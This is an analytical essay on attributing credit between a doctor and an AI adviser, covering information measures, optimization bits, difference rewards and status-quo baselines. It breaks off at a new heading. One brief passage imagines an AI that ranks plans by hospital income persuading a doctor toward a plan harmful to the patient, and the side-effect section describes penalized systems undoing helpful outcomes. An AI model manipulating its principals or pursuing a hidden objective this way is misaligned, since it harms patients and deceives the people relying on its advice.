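When someone asks an AI to write a text, the person acts first, and there may be no recommendation to override. The corresponding baseline is what the AI would write without the person's input. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much more probable the input makes the finished text. Call the input *x* and the text *y*. The information in the text is *I*(*y*) = −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model would produce exactly this text with no input. The information that remains once the input is known is *I*(*y* given *x*) = −log *p*(*y* given *x*). The human contribution is the share that the input accounts for:

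human contribution = *I*(*x*, *y*) ÷ *I*(*y*), where *I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* given *x*)

Suppose a model would write a certain poem unprompted with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the poem holds 300 bits. If a person's detailed draft raises the probability to 2⁻⁶⁰, 60 bits remain and the human contribution is 240/300 = 80%. If the person supplies only a title and the probability rises to 2⁻²⁷⁰, the human contribution is 30/300 = 10%.

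Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 originals of each. They had models polish the original or write a new text from its summary, its title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Scores fell in that order for each kind of text. Scores also fell when the model wrote a longer text from the same title. Instructions to write in an informal, formal, vivid or newslike style made little difference. The order stayed the same when one model calculated the probabilities for a text that another had written, which matters because many commercial systems don't provide theirs.

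In a comparison of 1,500 pairs of texts, the measure agreed with the majority of three human annotators 95.93% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and the annotators' instructions defined human contribution as the share of information that came from the human. The agreement shows that the formula matches people's judgments about that share, but not that they would call it authorship. Xie and colleagues also caution against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

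When the person's input is unknown, the method estimates the smallest contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. It assumes that a suitable prompt would leave at most a fixed amount of information per token (a word or part of a word), about 0.55 units for one of the models. For a 100-token text holding 200 units, that is at most 55 units, so at least 145, or 73%, would have to come from a human. With only 50 units in the text, the estimate would be −10%, which Xie and colleagues interpret as little or no necessary human contribution. On four collections of texts, a randomly chosen human-written text scored higher than a randomly chosen AI-written one 96% to 99% of the time. A person who writes in clichés could still score low, because clichés are easy to predict.

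The two information measures treat randomness differently. Douer and Meyer subtract what the automation explains and count the rest as human, assuming that the combined system contains no randomness of its own. Xie and colleagues count only what the human input explains, so randomness in the model's choice of words lowers the human share. Their scores fell when they made the model's choices more random.

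### A doctor who overrides at random

The AI is right for 80 of every 100 patients. Suppose it recommends each of the ten treatments equally often, and a doctor overrides some recommendations by picking one of the other nine treatments at random. Each override replaces a right treatment with a wrong one with probability 0.8, and a wrong treatment with the right one with probability 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.02. The table compares this doctor with others, assuming that all their overrides are spread evenly over the treatments and that the invented doctor makes only the nine overrides that change an outcome.

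| Doctor | Overrides | Recoveries | Credit against the unchecked AI | Responsibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| The invented doctor | 9 | 85 | +5 | 22% |
| Overrides 9 at random | 9 | 73 | −7 | 22% |
| Corrects all 20 AI mistakes | 20 | 100 | +20 | 41% |
| Overrides 50 at random | 50 | 41 | −39 | 78% |

The invented doctor and the doctor who makes nine random overrides have the same responsibility score, although their results differ by 12 recoveries. The doctor who overrides half of the recommendations at random scores almost twice as high as the one who makes no mistakes. The score rises as the doctor's choices become harder to predict from the recommendation, whether or not they suit the patients. A doctor whose choices harm patients can score high because the score correctly measures how much the doctor's choices change what patients receive.

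The text measure has the same weakness. A person who types a string of random words and asks the model to repeat them scores close to 100%, because the model would almost never have produced that string unprompted. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that asking for repetition has this effect. They found that telling the model to use rare words or to imitate human writing did little to inflate the score, but these instructions add almost no information to the prompt, unlike a random string.

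A separate measure of a choice's quality can distinguish a good override from a random one. Douer and Meyer define the reasonability of a choice as *e* raised to the power of (its expected payoff minus that of the best available choice). The best choice scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0. In their example, a system flags a signal. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the system alone, 1% based on the person's own reading alone, and 8% based on both. A correct choice earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. The person overrides the system. Overriding has an expected payoff of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for following the system, so the override has a reasonability of 1.

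The signal is real, and the person loses 20 points. Judged by this one case, the person's credit is −20 − 10 = −30, and the override counts as a spoiled case. Averaged over all the cases that would have looked the same at the time, the credit is 7.6 − (−8.4) = +16. The reasonability score ranks the two choices in the same order as the average, but its size depends on the unit of payment. If every payoff were a tenth as large, the reasonability of following the system would rise from practically 0 to 0.20, even though the decision itself would be the same.

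## Comparing with an action chosen at random

If someone drew each patient's treatment at random from the ten, 10 of the 100 patients would recover on average. The random-action baseline measures results from that level:

credit of the pair = value of the joint outcome − average value of an action drawn from a stated distribution

Compared with an action chosen at random, the doctor and the AI together add 85 − 10 = 75 recoveries. The doctor alone adds 65 − 10 = 55, and the unchecked AI adds 80 − 10 = 70. These can't be shares of the 75, because they add up to 125. Choosing at random removes both the doctor's judgment and the AI's, so the comparison measures what the two achieve together. Dividing that amount between them requires another rule.

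### Counting in bits

The best-known version of this comparison counts in bits. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay on how to quantify an agent's ability to get what it wants. First, rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. Next, find the probability that a draw from the baseline distribution would do at least as well as the outcome achieved. Finally, take the negative base-2 logarithm:

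bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, under the baseline distribution)

Each additional bit halves the chance of doing as well by luck. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because results that take skill can be extremely unlikely to happen by chance. Someone shuffling letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

For one of the 100 patients, a random treatment works with probability 1/10, so a recovery scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A failure scores 0, because a random treatment always does at least as well. The pair averages 0.85 × 3.3 = 2.8 bits per patient, the unchecked AI 2.7 and the doctor alone 2.2. A doctor who rolls a ten-sided die averages 0.3 bits, but this doctor scores 3.3 on the measure of control that ignores whether the result is good. Douer and Meyer's responsibility score also uses bits without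 ranking outcomes, so random overrides can raise it.

*A universal score for optimizers*, a blog post that proposes nearly the same formula, describes the score as a contest against a program that picks actions at random. This suggests estimating the score by simulating many random actions and counting how often they do as well as the actual choice. Nobody would prescribe at random to live patients, so the method needs a simulation or stored cases in which the result of every option is known. High scores also take many samples to confirm. If 3,000 random draws all do worse than the actual choice, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the choice scored about 10 bits or more. Random strategies would almost never do as well as a good chess player, so simple sampling can't show how good the player is.

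### One patient and 1,024 plans

Suppose a patient has several illnesses, and the treatment plan consists of ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to give a particular drug. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Assume that the hospital can rank them without ties and that each is equally likely under the baseline.

| Who chooses | Plan reached | Chance of doing as well at random | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
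| Doctor and AI together | Best | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| AI unchecked | 4th best | 1/256 | 8 |
| Doctor alone | 8th best | 1/128 | 7 |

The AI adds 10 − 7 = 3 bits to what the doctor would achieve alone, and the doctor adds 10 − 8 = 2 bits to what the AI would achieve unchecked. That leaves 5 of the 10 bits unassigned. Either party could have supplied them without the other, so they correspond to the overdetermined recoveries.

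Now suppose the AI gives the doctor a list of the top 16 plans, and the doctor picks the best one. Narrowing 1,024 plans to the top 16 takes log₂(1,024/16) = 6 bits, and picking the best of 16 takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which do add up to 10. The doctor's credit has doubled from 2 bits to 4, although the doctor, the AI and the final plan are the same. The 2 bits came from comparing the doctor's choice with the plan the AI would have put first, which was already the 4th best. The 4 bits come from comparing it with a random pick from the list, so the AI gets no credit for knowing which plans on the list are better than others.

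Six bits is also a low estimate of the list's value, because it is the score of the worst plan on the list. A plan picked at random from it would average 7.2 bits, which would leave 2.8 bits of credit for the doctor.

Stepwise credit depends heavily on the length of the list. If the AI passed on only the top 4 plans, it would get 8 bits and the doctor 2. If it passed on the top 64, it would get 4 and the doctor 6. The patient gets the best plan every time, but the doctor gets more credit than the AI once the list has more than 32 plans. Credit also depends on who narrows the list first. If the doctor ruled out all but the top 16 and the AI picked the best of those, the doctor would get the 6 bits and the AI the 4.

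### Randomizing the treatment, the advice or the decision to accept

In a case with both an adviser and a decider, "an action chosen at random" is ambiguous. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where an observer draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Randomizing a party's action similarly requires deciding which events belong to that party. The table shows the outcomes for the 100 patients when different things are randomized.

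| What is random | Recoveries | Whose credit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment | 10 | Doctor and AI together | 75 |
| The advice, which the doctor ignores | 65 | AI | 20 |
| The advice, which the doctor reviews as usual | 41 | AI | 44 |
| Whether the doctor accepts, by a fair coin | 72.5 | Doctor | 12.5 |
| Whether the doctor accepts, at the doctor's usual rate | 78.7 | Doctor | 6.3 |

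The third row assumes that the doctor corrects 35% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 2.5% of right ones, the same rates as with the real AI. Random advice is right for 10 patients and wrong for 90, so about 41 recover (9.75 + 31.5). In practice, the doctor would probably find random mistakes easier to spot and soon start ignoring the advice. The AI's credit therefore depends on how easily bad advice can mislead the doctor. If the doctor approved every recommendation, the credit would be 80 − 10 = 70. Replacing good advice with bad advice usually makes the AI look more valuable than withholding advice does.

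In the last two rows, a doctor who rejects the recommendation uses the treatment they would have chosen alone. The 58 patients for whom both parties are right recover whatever the coin decides. On average, a fair coin also leads to recovery for half of the 7 patients for whom only the doctor is right and half of the 22 for whom only the AI is right, for a total of 72.5 recoveries. This baseline is easy to beat, since a doctor who accepted every recommendation without reading it would get a credit of 80 − 72.5 = 7.5.

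The last row avoids this problem by using the invented doctor's own acceptance rate. This doctor accepts 91 of the 100 recommendations, so the baseline is to accept each one with probability 0.91, regardless of the patient's chart. The remaining credit of 6.3 recoveries comes from choosing the right recommendations to override. A doctor who always accepts gets no credit, because the baseline would then be to always accept too.

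### Aristocrat utility

Computer scientists use the same idea to train groups of programs that share a single result. Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call it aristocrat utility, a name that loosely refers to the difference between an agent's actual action and its average one:

aristocrat utility of a party = value of the joint outcome − average value if that party's action were redrawn from its usual choices, with the other parties' actions unchanged

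A simpler method replaces the party's action with one fixed default. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that choosing the default can be problematic. They add that aristocrat utility avoids this choice by averaging over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely its current policy is to pick each. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend aristocrat utility to agents that act in sequence, where later agents may respond to the randomly drawn replacement action.

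Tumer and Wolpert tested aristocrat utility on a problem in which 100 programs each decided whether one faulty measuring device should join a group. The aim was to bring the group's average error as close to zero as possible. When every program received the group's result as its reward, the programs learned poorly, because the other 99 choices obscured the effect of each program's own choice. They did best when each received its aristocrat utility. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat version outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20. Tumer and Wolpert also plotted the results of choosing devices at random, to show how much of any change with group size was due to the problem itself.

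Aristocrat utility works well as a training signal but badly as a measure of total credit. Suppose a doctor chooses the right treatment for 90% of patients with a certain set of symptoms. Each right choice scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and each wrong one 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Over 100 such patients, the total is 90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0. The total would also be 0 for a doctor who was right 20% of the time, because each doctor is compared with their own average. This is useful for training a program, since the signal separates the choices it should repeat from those it should avoid. A hospital comparing the two doctors would do better to use a uniform draw from the ten treatments as the baseline, which credits the first doctor with 90 − 10 = 80 recoveries and the second with 20 − 10 = 10.

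The result also depends on the cases used to measure the doctor's habit. The invented doctor's 6.3 recoveries come from an acceptance rate calculated over all 100 patients. Another option is to measure the habit only over cases with the same chart and the same recommendation. If the doctor would always make the same choice in those cases, the average over habits is what the doctor did, and the credit is 0 for every patient.

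Tumer and Wolpert also use a rank-based score they call intelligence, which is the share of an agent's possible moves that would have done no better than the one it chose, with everyone else's moves held fixed. A doctor who picks the best plan from the AI's list scores 1 whether the list has 16 plans or 2. Measured in bits, the same choice scores 4 with 16 plans and 1 with 2.

### Absurd options, near-duplicates and repeated choices

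The number of bits depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds 1,024 absurd plans to the original 1,024, such as giving the same drugs at fatal doses. The pair's score rises to 11 bits, the AI's to 9 and the doctor's to 8, although nobody has become more skilled. A commenter on Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a blog post comparing such measures, gives an extreme example in which the list includes a vast number of ways of breaking the laws of physics, so anyone who leaves those laws intact looks like an extremely good optimizer.

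Adding absurd plans doesn't change the differences between the scores. The AI still adds 3 bits to the doctor's result and the doctor still adds 2 to the AI's, because the absurd plans halve the chance of matching each result at random and so raise every score by 1 bit. Under stepwise accounting, however, the AI's share rises from 6 bits to 7, and the extra bit is credit for leaving out plans that no doctor would consider.

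Near-duplicates among the good options are more troublesome. Suppose someone splits the best plan into two equally good versions, one with pills in the morning and one with pills in the evening. Two plans out of 1,025 are now as good as the pair's choice, so the choice's score falls from 10 bits to 9. The AI's contribution falls from 3 bits to log₂(9/2) = 2.2, and the doctor's from 2 to log₂(5/2) = 1.3. A commenter on *A universal score for optimizers* makes the same objection about merging similar actions into one.

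That post also describes a paradox of repeated choices. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and earns that many points. Picking 8 scores 1.7 bits, because three of the ten numbers do at least as well. If the agent picks 8 twice, it earns 16 points. Only 15 of the 100 possible pairs total at least 16, so the score rises to 2.7 bits, although the agent only repeated its first idea. By the same logic, an AI that found one good protocol would gain credit every time a hospital used it. Yudkowsky notes a similar ambiguity in the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers did their optimization once, while the program has to optimize each game separately.

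The total also depends on whether one scores the 100 patients separately or together. Scored separately, the pair's 85 recoveries add up to 282 bits. If one treats the whole group as a single outcome, ranked by the number of recoveries, the score is 227 bits, because random prescribing could also have reached 85 recoveries by curing a different set of patients.

### Whose goal ranks the outcomes

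Bits of optimization are relative to a ranking, and the doctor and the AI may rank the same plans differently. Suppose the doctor ranks the 1,024 plans by how well they suit the patient's wish to stay at home, while the AI's designers trained it to rank them by expected survival. The pair settles on a plan that is first in the doctor's ranking and 64th in the AI's, which is 10 bits towards the doctor's goal and 4 towards the AI's. This suggests that the doctor steered the choice, but doesn't prove it, since the AI may have helped to find a plan that let the patient stay at home. When the two rankings agree, the two scores are equal, so comparing them gives no evidence about who steered.

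*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares AI systems with an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. It warns that an agent using its knowledge to pursue the wrong objective can produce much worse outcomes than that policy would. Suppose an AI that ranks plans by the hospital's income persuades the doctor to choose the plan that is 1,000th for the patient. The plan may be worth 10 bits towards income, but it is worth only 0.03 bits towards the patient's recovery, while a plan drawn at random averages 1.4 bits. The patient's score understates the harm because it can't fall below 0, even for the worst plan.

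If nobody knows an agent's goal, it is easy to invent one that fits. Thirty coin flips produce some sequence of heads and tails, and an agent that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes inferring the goal from part of the evidence and then checking whether it predicts the rest. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is relative to a known goal or a set of candidates. It avoids goals invented to fit the behaviour by allowing the candidates to be defined on variables other than the system's own actions. For example, a doctor's goal could be "the patient recovers" but not "the doctor prescribes whatever the doctor prescribes".

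### Counting how much better an outcome is

A ranking shows which plan is better but not by how much. Suppose the best plan gives the patient a 91% chance of recovery, the 4th best 90% and the 8th best 60%. The AI's 3 bits then raise the chance by 31 percentage points, and the doctor's 2 bits raise it by 1 point.

Ranking outcomes also can't settle which of two gambles is better, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains. Averaging bits gives an answer, but it can be wrong. Suppose a random choice is equally likely to lead to three outcomes with utilities (numerical values) of 0, 3 and 4. A safe treatment that always gives 3 is worth 0.58 bits. A risky one that gives 0 or 4 with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

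MacDermott tried to take utilities into account by measuring them from the worst possible outcome. The score was then based on the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary catastrophe that can never happen changes the scores. The worse the catastrophe, the closer they come to the ordinary bits, which ignore how much better one outcome is than another. A follow-up later in 2023 approached the problem from the other end, by listing conditions that a measure based on utilities should meet:

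- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- An action with the same expected utility as the default distribution scores 0.
- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions by a weighted coin scores the weighted average of their scores.

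There was also an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility under another name. But a measure meets the first six conditions only if it is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores 0 and divided by some scale. A simple example is:

score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) ÷ (utility difference between two fixed outcomes)

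If the two fixed outcomes are recovery and non-recovery, the doctor and the AI score 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 per patient, the same as the 75 recoveries per 100 patients given by plain subtraction. The theorem shows that anyone who wants bits with all six properties is likely to end up with ordinary differences in value, although a scale that depended on the utilities and the default in some clever way might reveal something new.

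Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed dropping the last condition. His score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the action's. One way to measure the disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*x*) log₂[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], where *p* is the default distribution and *q* the disturbed one. An action worse than the default has a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss. For one of the 100 patients, the pair scores 2.02 bits, the unchecked AI 1.65 and the doctor alone 0.96. The AI therefore adds 1.06 bits to the doctor's score, and the doctor adds 0.36 to the AI's. A drawback of this version is that it gives an infinite score to a pair who never failed and to the pair that is certain to find the best of the 1,024 plans. Reversing the roles of *p* and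 *q* would give the latter pair 10 bits.

### Choosing the default distribution

Drawing every plan with the same probability is only one possible baseline. People often judge a solution by how hard it would be for another person to find. Yudkowsky observes that a solution that seems obvious to a human earns little admiration, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests measuring against a reference agent. For a doctor, this could be a typical junior colleague.

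Suppose junior doctors choose the best of the 1,024 plans one time in eight, one of the top 4 a quarter of the time, one of the top 8 half the time, and one of the top 16 three quarters of the time.

| | Every plan equally likely | Choices of junior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's score | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| AI adds to the doctor alone | 3 | 2 |
| Doctor adds to the unchecked AI | 2 | 1 |
| AI's share, stepwise | 6 | 0.4 |
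| Doctor's share, stepwise | 4 | 2.6 |

The stepwise verdict reverses because most junior doctors would have chosen one of the top 16 plans anyway, although a list of those plans is impressive compared with a blind draw. The figures for what each party adds to the other can't reverse in this example under any distribution. The AI's plan ranks 4th and the doctor's ranks 8th, so a random choice is at least as likely to do at least as well as the doctor as it is to do at least as well as the AI.

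A commenter on MacDermott's post objects that choosing the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure should reflect this. But a distribution that makes tacos improbable in the desert already contains most of what we wanted to learn about the task's difficulty. Similarly, anyone who can say how often junior doctors find each of the 1,024 plans already knows most of what there is to know about the case's difficulty.

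A reply in the same discussion is that an experiment can supply the distribution. Suppose someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes that the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without it. If the robot tidies the room, it has achieved log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. Being certain that the robot will succeed doesn't reduce this figure, because the bits measure the difference between the actual world and one without the robot. To avoid relying on beliefs, one can set up the same mess twice and record what happens with and without the robot.

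This answers the objection that the distribution exists only in someone's head, but two difficulties remain. Rare events take many trials to measure. If the room never tidied itself in 100 trials without the robot, the chance could still be as high as 3%, which would make the robot's work worth only about 5 bits. Establishing 11 bits would take about 6,000 trials. The experimenter also has to decide what "without the robot" means. Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) asks whether an optimizer's matter should be absent or present but inactive, and what would count as inactive.

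A commenter on Altair's post suggests replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, every possible signal would be equally likely. This baseline separates skill from physical power, so a paralysed person doesn't count as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm. Altair replies that random output can be very destructive and is not the natural default. A car with no driver stays where it is, but a car with random controls runs into things. In the invented patient example, 20 of the 100 patients recover without treatment, but only 10 recover if someone prescribes at random.

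## Comparing with the status quo

The 20 patients who recover without treatment are one answer to the question of what would have happened anyway. The status-quo baseline measures a result against such an answer:

credit = value achieved − value if neither the doctor nor the AI had intervened

"Intervened" can mean several things. If neither the doctor nor the AI acts, the hospital may follow its standard protocol, or the patients may go untreated. The hospital may have connected the AI to its pharmacy, so that the AI's choice takes effect unless someone stops it. Or someone else may make the same choices later. Suppose, for example, that another hospital would make the pair's 85 correct choices a week later, too late to help 6 of those patients.

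| What happens otherwise | Recoveries | Credit, doctor alone | Credit, AI unchecked | Credit, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital follows its protocol | 70 | −5 | +10 | +15 |
| Nobody treats the patients | 20 | +45 | +60 | +65 |
| The AI's choice takes effect unless stopped | 80 | −15 | 0 | +5 |
| Another hospital treats them a week later | 79 | −14 | +1 | +6 |

The doctor working alone achieves 5 fewer recoveries than the protocol and 45 more than no treatment. The first figure matters to a hospital deciding whether its doctors may depart from the protocol, and the second to a patient deciding whether to see the doctor. The AI stays 15 recoveries ahead of the doctor in every row, because each row subtracts the same number from both. The choice of status quo therefore doesn't affect which of them does better alone, but it can affect whether either counts as an improvement.

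As with the random-action baseline, the separate credits are not shares of the pair's credit. They would add up to it only if there were 60 recoveries under the status quo.

Existing practice also changes over time. Once the hospital adds the AI to its protocol, existing practice gives 85 recoveries and the pair's credit falls to 0, although the AI is as useful as before. Using last year's records as the baseline can also mislead, because this year's patients may be sicker. The hospital can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some current patients to the old protocol. Researchers can rarely assign patients to no treatment at all, so for that baseline they have to rely on people who refused treatment or waited for it, and these people may differ from other patients.

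### What happens when the doctor stays silent

A software setting can decide which status quo applies. Suppose the doctor has to approve each recommendation before the pharmacy acts on it. If the doctor says nothing, nobody gets treatment and 20 patients recover, so the doctor's credit is 85 − 20 = 65. Then the hospital changes the setting so that recommendations go ahead unless the doctor objects within an hour. Now 80 patients recover if the doctor says nothing, and the credit falls to 85 − 80 = 5, even though the doctor reads the same charts and overrides the same recommendations under both settings. In one simulator of sepsis care, the AI's treatment likewise goes ahead unless the clinician objects.

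The same goes for the weapon operator in Douer and Meyer's model. The operator's agreement with the module is necessary for a shot that needs approval, but has no effect on a shot that the weapon would have fired anyway.

The 65 is what the hospital would lose if the doctor stopped responding and nobody changed the setting. If the hospital could change the setting in a minute, it would lose only 5. Most of the 65 then comes from the rule that someone must click, and anyone who clicked would get credit for that part.

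### Difference rewards and default actions

The same choice arises in training programs that share one reward. The simpler alternative to aristocrat utility, with its fixed default action, gives each program a difference reward:

difference reward = team's reward − team's reward with this program's action replaced by a default action

A program's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that program had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did. Castellini and colleagues explain that any change of action that raises a program's difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the program did. Calculating that term requires the whole reward function or a simulator that can return to the same state and try the default. When neither is available, they train a neural network to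 predict the term.

For the invented doctor, the difference reward over the 100 patients is 5 if the default is signing the recommendation, 15 if it is prescribing the protocol drug and 65 if it is prescribing nothing.

A poorly chosen default does limited harm in training. It may slow learning, but subtracting 80, 70 or 20 from the doctor's total doesn't change which set of prescriptions is best. The choice matters more for credit, because the default determines the size of the figure and sometimes its sign.

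Many actions also have no obvious neutral version. Driving straight ahead is a sensible default on a straight road but dangerous on a bend, and a zero dose of insulin may kill a patient who depends on it. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, objects that choosing a default by hand requires detailed knowledge of the task and must be repeated for each new one. Averaging over the actions a party might have chosen avoids picking a default, but the usual calculation needs a finite list of actions, and a steering angle can take any value. One could sample a few angles at random, but the network that estimates the team's reward may be inaccurate for those angles because its training data included few examples of them.

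Huang solves this by drawing the default from the program's own record of past actions. At each training step, the method picks one past action, substitutes it for the current one and estimates how well the team would have done. The method is more likely to pick actions that the program takes often, and the network has been trained extensively to estimate their value.

Huang tested this on simulated cars that drive close together on a highway and steer around oncoming vehicles. With three cars and two obstacles, the collision rate after training was 6.7%, compared with 76% to nearly 100% for five existing methods. Most of this gap may not be due to the default, because the methods built for discrete actions could only choose among five coarse moves, such as changing lane or slowing down. In a fairer test, every version had continuous steering, and the learned default still did better than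 a fixed default of zero steering, the average of 32 past actions, and an average over randomly sampled actions. Each experiment had only three runs.

The defaults changed as the cars learned. Early in training, two of the cars mostly drew defaults close to straight ahead. After 100,000 episodes, they mostly drew a slight left turn, which was how they had learned to avoid the obstacles.

A moving default makes credit depend on a party's history. Suppose a doctor has always prescribed an old drug that works for 50 of every 100 patients, then switches to a new one that works for 80. At first the record contains only the old drug, and the doctor's credit is 80 − 50 = 30 per 100 patients. When half of the record is the new drug, the default is the average of the two rates, 65, and the credit is 15. As the new drug makes up more of the record, the credit approaches 0, although the doctor is still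 prescribing the better drug.

### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

The status quo also depends on when the comparison begins. Researchers who try to keep AI systems from causing unwanted side effects have studied this closely, because they want to penalize a system for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three baselines:

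- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was before the system began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted.
- The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing.

A patient arrives on Monday with an infection and a health score of 50. Without treatment, the score would fall by 10 points a day. On Monday, the doctor follows the AI's advice and gives an antibiotic, which clears the infection and raises the score to 70 by Tuesday, where it would stay without further treatment. On Tuesday, they add a second drug. The patient reacts badly to it, and the score falls to 60 by Wednesday.

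| Baseline on Wednesday | Score under the baseline | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | +10 |
| Inaction since Monday | 30 | +30 |
| Inaction on Tuesday only | 70 | −10 |

Comparing with the starting state leaves out the decline that the antibiotic prevented. The inaction baseline includes that decline, but it gives a single good total, which hides the mistake with the second drug. Only the stepwise comparison shows the mistake separately. The steps add up to the total of 30 only if one follows each step's effects through to Wednesday. The antibiotic then scores 70 − 30 = 40 and the second drug −10. Scoring the antibiotic on Tuesday would give it only 70 − 40 = 30, because that would leave out Tuesday's prevented decline.

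Krakovna and colleagues studied how a system would behave if its designers penalized it for departing from each baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In one example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner, and the system may take the dish away because eating it would change the world. In another, the baseline is inaction, and the system gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. After collecting the reward, the system has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the system had done nothing. Under stepwise inaction, it has no such reason, because a vase it has already rescued would stay safe if left alone.

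A version of the vase problem arises when assigning credit. Suppose a doctor saves a dying patient in the morning, then kills the patient with a careless injection in the afternoon. The inaction baseline gives 0, since the patient would have died anyway. The stepwise baseline gives +1 for the morning and −1 for the afternoon. The total is the same, but a hospital reviewing the injection needs the separate figures.

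Stepwise credit can mislead when stopping halfway is dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of surviving without surgery, no chance if the surgeon leaves after the first cut, and a 98% chance if the surgeon completes the operation. The first cut scores 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, and the rest of the operation scores 0.98 − 0 = +0.98. The total of +0.48 measures the operation fairly. But if one surgeon makes the cut and another finishes, the first appears to have done harm, and the second gets about twice as much credit as the whole operation deserves.

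### Using what is normal as the default

Philosophers who study causal judgment propose that people compare what happened with what would have been normal. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that when something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine the normal thing in its place, but that when something normal happens, they seldom imagine an abnormal alternative. "Normal" here covers what usually happens, what the rules require and how a thing is supposed to work.

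In one of their experiments, an intern needs signatures from the pharmacist and the attending doctor to give a patient a drug. The pharmacist confirms that the drug is in stock and signs, as the job requires. The doctor also signs, although hospital policy forbids the drug for such patients. The patient recovers with no ill effects. Both signatures were necessary, yet participants were more willing to agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did. Because the patient recovered, a wish to blame the rule-breaker for harm can't easily explain these answers.

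Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) formalize this idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They use equations to describe how each event depends on others, and they rank possible situations from more to less normal. An event counts as a cause if changing it changes the outcome and the resulting situation is at least as normal as the actual one. In the drug story, a situation in which the doctor refuses is more normal than what happened, so the doctor's signature counts as a cause. The pharmacist's signature does not, because a situation in which the pharmacist refuses without reason while the doctor still breaks the policy is less normal than what happened. When several events count as causes, those with more normal alternatives rank as better causes.

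The comparison is difficult when different kinds of normality conflict. Suppose a doctor signs every recommendation unread, although the hospital's rules require reading the charts, and 80 patients recover. If the doctor read the charts, 85 would recover, the same number as with the invented doctor.

| What the doctor would normally do | Recoveries | Credit for signing unread |
|---|---|---|
| Sign unread, as on every other day | 80 | 0 |
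| Read the charts, as the rules require | 85 | −5 |

If the default were instead to withhold the signature, leaving the patients untreated, the credit would be 80 − 20 = +60. Requiring the default to be normal rules this one out, because withholding every signature is neither the doctor's habit nor the hospital's policy, but it doesn't determine which of the other two figures to use.

One objection is that a measurement should not depend on anyone's rules. Two hospitals with identical patients, prescriptions and recoveries could assign a doctor different credit because one has a stricter handbook. A hospital could also improve its doctors' scores by rewriting the handbook to require less of them. *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (Samland and Waldmann, 2016) raises a related doubt about the experiments, arguing that participants asked what caused an outcome may be answering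 a question about who is accountable for it.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that their model keeps the two ingredients separate. The equations describe what would happen under each change, and people with different norms can agree on them. The ranking of situations only affects which of those changes count. In the signing example, people with different norms can agree that 80 patients recover with an unread signature, 85 with a careful review and 20 with no signature, and use their norms only to choose which difference to report.

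The reply is persuasive as long as the norm is published with the figure. It fails when a report says only that "the doctor's credit is −5", because readers will take the figure to be about the doctor alone when it also depends on the handbook. Norms are also hard to leave out. Even using "no treatment" as the status quo requires someone to decide that it is the relevant alternative in a hospital that never leaves such patients untreated.

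### When someone else would have done it later

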